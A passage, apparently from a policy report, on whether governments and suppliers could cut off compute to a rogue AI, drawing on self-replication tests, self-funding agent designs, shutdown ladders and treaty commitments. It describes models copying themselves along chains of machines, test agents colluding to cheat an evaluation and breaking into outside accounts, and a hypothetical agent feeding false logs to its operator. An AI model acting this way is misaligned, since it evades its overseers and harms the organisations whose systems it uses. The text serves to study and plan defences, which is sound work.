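| 16 | About 270,000 | About 27,000 |
| 3,200 | About 1,360 | 140 |
| 80,000 | 59 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 48 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 0 |

The real numbers must be well below most of these ceilings, because some of the "other" owners are very large and leave less for the rest. But the world has added a lot of chips since January, which raises the ceilings.

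The objection that one willing supplier is enough seems right for a single copy of the AI. To cut it off, nearly every owner of suitable hardware would have to refuse, and the coalition could not even list those owners. One supplier is still enough for an AI that needs 3,200 chips, but it would have to be a company with at least tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment. A government could find most of the companies like that in its territory.

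If a rogue AI needs a million chips, whether it can get them depends on a few large firms. Suppose every owner can spare a tenth of its chips. The smaller owners could then supply 435,000 between them, and Google, the largest of the five giants, could supply about 375,000. Together that is only about 810,000, so the AI would need at least two of the giants, as well as a great deal of help from everyone else.

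If the AI needs 100,000 chips, the largest owners can't cut it off by themselves, because the smaller owners have 435,000 to spare. The coalition's best hope in that case is that those chips would be scattered over many hosts, which would make them much less useful for training. This obstacle will shrink if methods for training across scattered machines keep improving.

These counts cover chip owners, who often don't use their chips themselves. OpenAI gets most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. If a rogue AI were running on its own developer's rented machines, two or three cloud companies could cut off most of those machines, provided they knew it was there. But Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI computing probably doesn't go to the frontier companies, so a coalition limited to those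 companies and their cloud providers would leave a lot out.

### Tests of self-replication

An AI also has to obtain chips and get itself running on them. *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, divides this into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying out the weights, starting a copy on new computers, and staying there for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. In 15 of the families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The models could rent computers from cloud providers but struggled with identity checks, and AISI did not consider any of them a credible threat.

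Later models did better, though unevenly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the leading models in the third quarter of 2025 were weaker at starting copies and keeping them running than at obtaining computing power and money. This makes a coalition's task harder, because refusing to sell is meant to stop the AI from obtaining these resources. But AISI tested each step separately and, where it could, used simulated cloud companies and payment processors, which may be easier to fool than real ones.

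Models' success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI still thought models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions" and had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

In May 2026 Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published a test of the whole process, in which they instructed models to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's best model of May 2025 succeeded in 6% of the runs it did not refuse, and its February 2026 model succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% in August 2025 to 33% in March 2026, although the newer one refused in more than half of its runs. These models could not access their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5, whose weights are openly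 published. The openly published models copied themselves, and the best succeeded 33% of the time.

Air and colleagues also had a model copy itself along a chain of machines. They rented four, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, from three small cloud companies, and gave the model on the first machine a single instruction. It copied itself to the second machine, that copy did the same to the third, and the third copied itself to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the initial instruction. Each copy had everything it needed on its own machine, so switching off the first would not have stopped the others.

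The targets were easy because Air and colleagues had built each with one simple weakness and no defences. They had also told the model to attack. Real companies with GPUs usually have someone monitoring them, or at least a bill that rises with use. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts were more worried about criminals using such agents than about an AI acting alone. A withholding coalition may find the two threats hard to separate, because a criminal who launches an agent and loses control of it has also given it its first computers.

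The speed of improvement matters more than any one of these rates, and both companies have released stronger models since. Meanwhile, Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's safety rules no longer treat replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

### Agents that pay their own way

An AI does not need to break in if it can pay. Sigil Wen's open-source project Conway, described in TBPN Digest (2026), gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet so that it can rent computers, buy web addresses and pay for its own use of a model without a person approving each step. The agent is meant to earn enough to cover these costs. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), by researchers in Singapore and Berkeley, describes a similar cycle in which an agent sells work online, pays its running costs and launches more agents on rented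 machines. In the paper's example, the agent earns $5 and spends 75 cents.

These are only designs, so they don't show that an agent can find steady customers. People have begun to test this by having agents trade or do freelance work. An agent that shared 16 H100s with 24 others would need to earn only $1.92 an hour, or about $46 a day, to cover its part of the rent. One running alone on the same chips would need $1,152 a day, which is much harder.

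An agent that buys access to someone else's model is easier to stop than one that runs its own weights, because the company serving the model can close the agent's account. The agent could switch to another provider, though, since the big cloud companies all offer openly published models as well as the leading closed ones.

Wen's agents are not rogue, because their owner wants them to operate this way, but they may make such customers look less suspicious. A small cloud company that never meets its customers might once have looked more closely at an account that paid in cryptocurrency and had no human behind it. If thousands of harmless agents buy computing this way, a rogue AI that does the same will not stand out.

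### Unwitting suppliers in the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on the test. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). (METR is an independent evaluator of AI systems.)

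OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had got into four accounts on four outside services without their owners' consent. They used one account to pass on traffic and prepare the attack, used another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. They also used free public websites as any visitor could.

One of the agents' bases was a computing space belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, explains that the customer had left the space unsecured and that Modal's own systems were never compromised, contrary to early reports. Modal was supplying the agents through a genuine customer, and neither Modal nor the customer knew it.

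No supplier in this case was willing, yet the agents had storage, a base and a route to the internet. There are also many more possible unwitting suppliers than cloud companies, because every customer of a cloud company is one. If a cloud company has 10,000 customers, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting an AI in during a year, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. Even a company that is completely loyal to the coalition could therefore be an unwitting supplier.

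OpenAI was already running the agents' models, so the outside systems did not need the GPUs that this takes. That made OpenAI the agents' largest unwitting supplier, and it makes the incident only weak evidence that an escaped AI could find a host for its weights. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after the attack had ended. The incident is therefore strong evidence that a host may not know what its machines are doing.

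Hugging Face could also unwittingly supply a rogue AI with model weights. In some of the runs by Air and colleagues, the model downloaded its weights from Hugging Face's public site instead of copying them from its own machine, though nobody had suggested this. A rogue AI built on an openly published model can get a copy of itself wherever such files are available, so it is hardly possible to deny it the weights.

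### What identity checks can and cannot do

Some evidence suggests that the strict customer checks Barnett, Scher and Abecassis propose for cloud companies would reduce unwitting supply. Identity checks were among the tasks that models in *RepliBench* struggled with. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to open accounts there, but OpenAI told METR that it had not seen them succeed. Checks also leave a record of who paid, which investigators can follow.

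Checks work best on large orders. A customer who wants 100,000 chips has to negotiate a contract worth billions of dollars, usually with people who will ask what the chips are for. An AI would need a very convincing company to get such a contract. Only a few suppliers could fill the order, so they could investigate each buyer properly.

Rules that applied only to customers renting at least 1,000 chips would miss smaller orders, and a customer just below the limit could run 62 copies of a one-terabyte model. Lowering the limit to 16 chips would cover that customer, but also a vast number of ordinary businesses and university laboratories. It would still miss the smaller models that run on one or two chips. The checks would also have to cover every country with GPUs to rent. Air and colleagues used hosts in four countries for one small experiment.

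Even a perfect identity check establishes only who opened the account. Modal's customer was real, so it would have passed one. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that a mid-sized firm runs on leased machines. The agent escapes the firm's control and creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, while feeding the firm false logs. The AI then has chips from a data centre that has checked its customer and is being paid. An AI could also hire a person with a clean record to rent machines in their own name, without telling them what the machines were for.

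To catch cases like these, a host would have to monitor its customers' machines, for instance by flagging an account whose GPU use changes suddenly. Many customers pay for privacy and would object. The check also wouldn't help against an AI running on its developer's own hardware, where there is no customer to identify. The developer would have to notice the problem itself, and OpenAI was slow to do so in July.

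## What exercises and response plans do about the missing party

Once somebody notices a rogue AI, governments have to get its suppliers to stop serving it. Some suppliers may be unwilling, and others may be in a rival country whose help the coalition needs but doesn't have. Crisis exercises and published response plans give some idea of how governments would deal with a missing party.

### A cyberattack with no known culprit

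In spring 2025 the American research organisation RAND began running an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs over two months. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The mix ranged from one official in the third group to all officials in the fourth. All the players took the roles of members of the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security.

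In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

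The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They did not think a government could do both. A government that wrongly blamed China in the first week could therefore lose a necessary coalition partner before it knew it needed China's help. An AI that could plant false evidence would have a reason to make the attack look Chinese.

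Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. In all four runs they wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance, for discussing a rogue AI. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, though it might be hard to threaten a government while asking for its help. In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Members of a coalition might then be unable to trust the messages they used to coordinate.

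Role-play of this kind can show which questions officials are likely to get stuck on. Attribution came up in all four groups despite their different backgrounds, though the scenario made that likely by not naming the culprit. The exercise can't show how often a real government would misidentify the culprit. Nobody played China, so it also couldn't test whether China would cooperate or what it would ask for in return. The players' pessimism about fighting the AI partly reflects the scenario, in which the AI had spread worldwide before they knew it existed.

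### Six ways to stop one AI

The Brown University study by Colgan and colleagues covers an easier case, a moderately dangerous AI running on hardware that American authorities can identify. It ranks the possible responses, with the least precise and most costly at the bottom of this table.

| Step | Who has to act | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
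| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it and cancel its credentials | The developer and the cloud company | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Network carriers, internet exchanges and the data centre's landlord | There are many companies to reach, any missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
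| 6. Cut off grid power | The utility, the grid operator and the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers outside the United States |

The ladder gives people several chances to stop the AI, but Colgan and colleagues warn against treating failures at different steps as independent. If they were independent, and each step had an even chance of failing, all six would fail only one time in 64. But a capable AI could make the upper steps all fail together by persuading or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, and by feeding them false reports so that they saw no need for one.

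The fifth step is itself a weakest-link problem. If an AI's site has ten network paths, and companies have a 95% chance of closing each one in time, they will close all ten only about 60% of the time. One open path is enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere within minutes.

The fourth step needs only the data centre's operator. If the operator won't act voluntarily, a court could order it to, which Colgan and colleagues consider the realistic route. They consider the grid a weak backstop, partly because in two recent cases data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Heatmap News' *Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the American grid were not written for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, and that the AI might have time to copy itself elsewhere before a court issued an order.

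These findings concern American law, and the study leaves out international coordination and the most extreme emergencies, in which officials might disregard the legal obstacles. Its most important assumption is that the AI cannot quickly re-establish itself on other machines. Colgan and colleagues concede that some agents seem able to do this, and that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an AI that can move before officials detect it and issue an order. Even when the AI cannot move quickly, its building is known and one government is in charge, they find no fast and lawful way to cut the power.

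### Making refusal compulsory

Those obstacles matter because the argument that one willing supplier is enough assumes that nobody can stop that supplier. The main reply is that suppliers do not have to stop voluntarily. A government can change its laws to let it quickly close, disconnect or seize a data centre on its own territory. It might be able to disable one abroad with a cyberattack or a bomb. If any of several governments could do this alone, stopping a defector would follow the best-shot rule, under which the most capable government's effort is enough. The coalition would no longer need every supplier to agree, as long as one enforcer could reach whichever supplier defected.

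Enforcement can deter suppliers, which lowers p, each one's chance of defecting. In the earlier example of five hosting firms, only an expected penalty of more than $50 million would stop firm A from becoming the AI's sole seller. If A thinks it has a one in four chance of getting caught, the fine has to be more than $200 million. A small firm might not have that much to lose, so threatening its managers with prison might work better.

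Deterrence has to be very effective when there are many suppliers. With 200 suppliers, cutting each one's chance of defecting in a year from 2% to 0.2% only lowers the risk of at least one defection from 98% to 33%. Cutting each supplier's chance to 0.02% still leaves a 4% risk.

Enforcers can also shorten the time that each defector helps the AI. Let T be the average time, in years, before somebody stops a defector. At any given moment, each supplier then has a chance of roughly pT of being an active defector, and the chance that the AI has at least one is

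1 − (1 − pT)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for 200 suppliers.

| Each supplier's chance of defecting in a year | If a defector helps for a year | If it helps for a week | If it helps for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 7% | 1% |
| 0.2% | 33% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

In the first row, about four suppliers still defect every year, however quickly enforcers stop them. An AI that needs constant power to operate at scale would be far worse off with a supplier 7% of the time than 98% of the time, but an AI trying only to survive could stay stored on a disk until the next supplier defects. The formula also assumes that one defection does not lead to another, which is too optimistic if the AI can use each host to reach the next.

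The best-shot rule has drawbacks too. Disabling a foreign data centre is costly and dangerous, so each capable government has a reason to leave the job to another. Enforcers also face the unilateralist's curse. If five governments each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to attack, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one did.

### Hidden, nuclear-armed and fast

Enforcers have to find a defector before they can stop it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that tracking down a rogue AI could be "very difficult or effectively impossible", but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that satellite images would easily reveal undeclared data centres. Both claims could be right, because the first is about any computer an AI might use and the second is about large sites.

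Secrecy also weakens deterrence. If firm A's chance of getting caught falls from one in four to one in 100, the fine needed to deter it rises from $200 million to $5 billion. No fine deters a supplier that doesn't know it is serving the AI, but it will probably cooperate once told.

A nuclear-armed defector may be easy to find but too dangerous to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* is the most developed attempt to deal with such states. It argues that countries can already sabotage each other's AI projects, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would start with espionage and secret sabotage, such as making a rival's chips fail more often. It could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally to physical attacks, though Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks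 would probably be unnecessary. They also think hiding data centres underground would be slow and extremely expensive, and would still leave them open to hackers and disloyal staff.

This argument is more convincing for stopping a rival from building a dangerous AI than for cutting off one that already exists. A large training project is hard to hide and takes months, and a saboteur can ruin it without anyone being sure it was sabotage. A finished AI can run on far fewer machines, and if it is skilled at hacking, it may help its host keep saboteurs out. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that once one powerful AI is loose, people may never regain control.

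The threat of a physical attack is also credible only if the host government thinks others would rather risk nuclear war than leave the AI running. That is plausible if they expect the AI to kill everyone, but much less so if it mostly steals money. The standoff works only among states that respond sensibly to threats, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. Under this plan, the coalition would deter a country like China but try to stop a country like North Korea from getting enough chips to matter.

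A fast AI is a problem even when every host is findable and unarmed. Suppose the AI spreads from each host to an average of r new ones a day, and enforcers take T days to shut a host down. As in an epidemic, the AI keeps spreading if rT is greater than 1. In the test by Air and colleagues, a model copied itself along a chain of machines about once every 54 minutes, so enforcers would have had to shut down each machine faster than that to break the chain. Those machines had no defences, so spreading through real companies should take longer. But even if each host took a day, the AI would keep spreading if a court needed a week to issue an order.

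Automatic shutdowns would be faster. According to Axios, OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face break-in and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems. Such a system could stop an AI on OpenAI's machines before anyone could call a meeting, but it would not help once the AI was running on someone else's machines.

### What the proposals do about outsiders

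Some early proposals relied mainly on cooperation. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside suggested an off-switch shared by countries including the United States, Britain and China, which could quickly deactivate AI systems everywhere in an emergency. They also suggested making cloud companies legally liable for rogue AIs on their machines, so that they would check what they were hosting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) still included joint off-switches but sharply criticized voluntary pauses in AI development. It argued that each side would suspect the other of working in secret, and that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged".

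*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* compares five plans, including two of its own. The first of those two is a moratorium on making new AI chips. The second, Last-minute Wake-up, is for a world that acts only after serious harm, and starts with an emergency shutdown followed by worldwide monitoring of AI chips. The table shows how these proposals would affect a supplier that refused to take part. It also includes a proposal from *Superintelligence Strategy* for chips that need a licence to keep running.

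| Proposal | Who has to take part | What happens to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Shared off-switch | Every country whose machines it is meant to stop | Its machines keep running |
| Liability for cloud companies | Governments whose courts can reach the companies | Nothing, unless it has business or assets in those countries |
| Last-minute Wake-up | Ideally every country with many AI chips | It may face emergency measures without its consent |
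| Moratorium on chip production | Chipmaking countries, or one state acting alone as a last resort | It gets no new chips but keeps its old ones |
| Deterrence by sabotage | One capable state | It faces sabotage and possibly attack |
| Licensed chips | Chip companies and the governments that regulate them | Its licensed chips stop when the licence runs out |

The moratorium is easier to impose than most of these measures because it targets a few dozen advanced factories, which are expensive and fragile. Rival governments could also check for themselves that the factories had stopped. If countries acted before anyone had built the hardware for a dangerous AI, the moratorium might delay such an AI by decades. But a rogue AI that was already running would keep the chips it had.

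Licensed chips would remove that advantage. They would shut themselves down unless they received a coded authorisation at regular intervals, so an AI would need continuing permission to use even the chips it already had. If the coalition knew which chips the AI was using, it could withhold the next authorisation without entering the building or even knowing where it was. This would work better than sabotage against a nuclear-armed defector, because letting a licence lapse is much less provocative than an attack. It would help against a hidden defector only if the coalition could identify that defector's chips or was prepared to stop everyone's.

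*Technical Requirements* grades each measure for readiness and gives its lowest grade to controls built into chips, meaning that they lack even working prototypes. Hendrycks and colleagues say chip companies could add some features to existing designs through firmware updates, but they do not expect perfect security. A defector might refuse the update or use chips from a country outside the scheme. The measures with the highest grade include tracking chip shipments, watching for new factories and checking that existing ones have shut down. Governments are therefore better equipped to restrict an outsider's future supply than to switch off the chips it already has.

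### What remains when cooperation fails

If a rogue AI has spread worldwide and some countries won't help, the remaining options are crude. Vermeer, a RAND researcher, examined technical ways to fight such an AI. Shutting down the internet could slow its spread and make it harder for its copies to work together. A shutdown would also cripple essential services, and would probably be incomplete because the internet spans the world and has so many alternative routes. The missing party would be a problem here too, since any network that stayed up could carry the AI's traffic.

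Another option is to release a second AI to hunt the first, or a simpler program that multiplies and competes with it for computing resources. This would be more precise than switching off the internet, but nobody knows whether it would beat a sophisticated rogue AI, and the second AI might also escape control. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide.

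*Technical Requirements* reaches a similar view. For an AI spread across personal computers, it suggests research into shutting down parts of the electricity grid, cyber weapons that spread widely, and electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a large area, but it describes their effectiveness as uncertain. The RAND players also raised electromagnetic weapons when they ran out of less harmful ideas. All of these measures would harm hospitals and food supplies as well as the computers running the AI, so a coalition should be willing to pay a holdout a great deal before resorting to them.

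### Who has promised what

Existing commitments fall far short of any of these plans. The most relevant is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies as signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It listed only nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI.

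*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the talks. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, only Microsoft is listed as a signatory. The Dutch government, which controls ASML's exports, is also listed, but Taiwan and South Korea, where most of the advanced chip and memory factories are, are not. No chipmaker or electricity company is listed.

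The promises are also narrower than the list of signatories might suggest. Developers promise to be able to shut down model operations "within their control", which does not cover a rogue AI running on another company's machines. The declaration has no provision for denying such an AI chips, electricity or hosting, or for penalizing suppliers that serve one. Signatories do promise to share timely warnings of serious incidents in which people lose control of an AI. This could reduce unwitting supply by alerting cloud companies that would refuse a rogue AI if they knew one was loose.

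National laws could cover some of the companies that did not sign. In the United States, members of both parties in Congress back an AI Kill Switch Act, which would force technology companies to build shutdown mechanisms into their AI systems. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes the bill and opposes it. Such a law could cover Google and Meta whether or not they signed anything in Paris, but it would not cover Chinese companies running AI in China.
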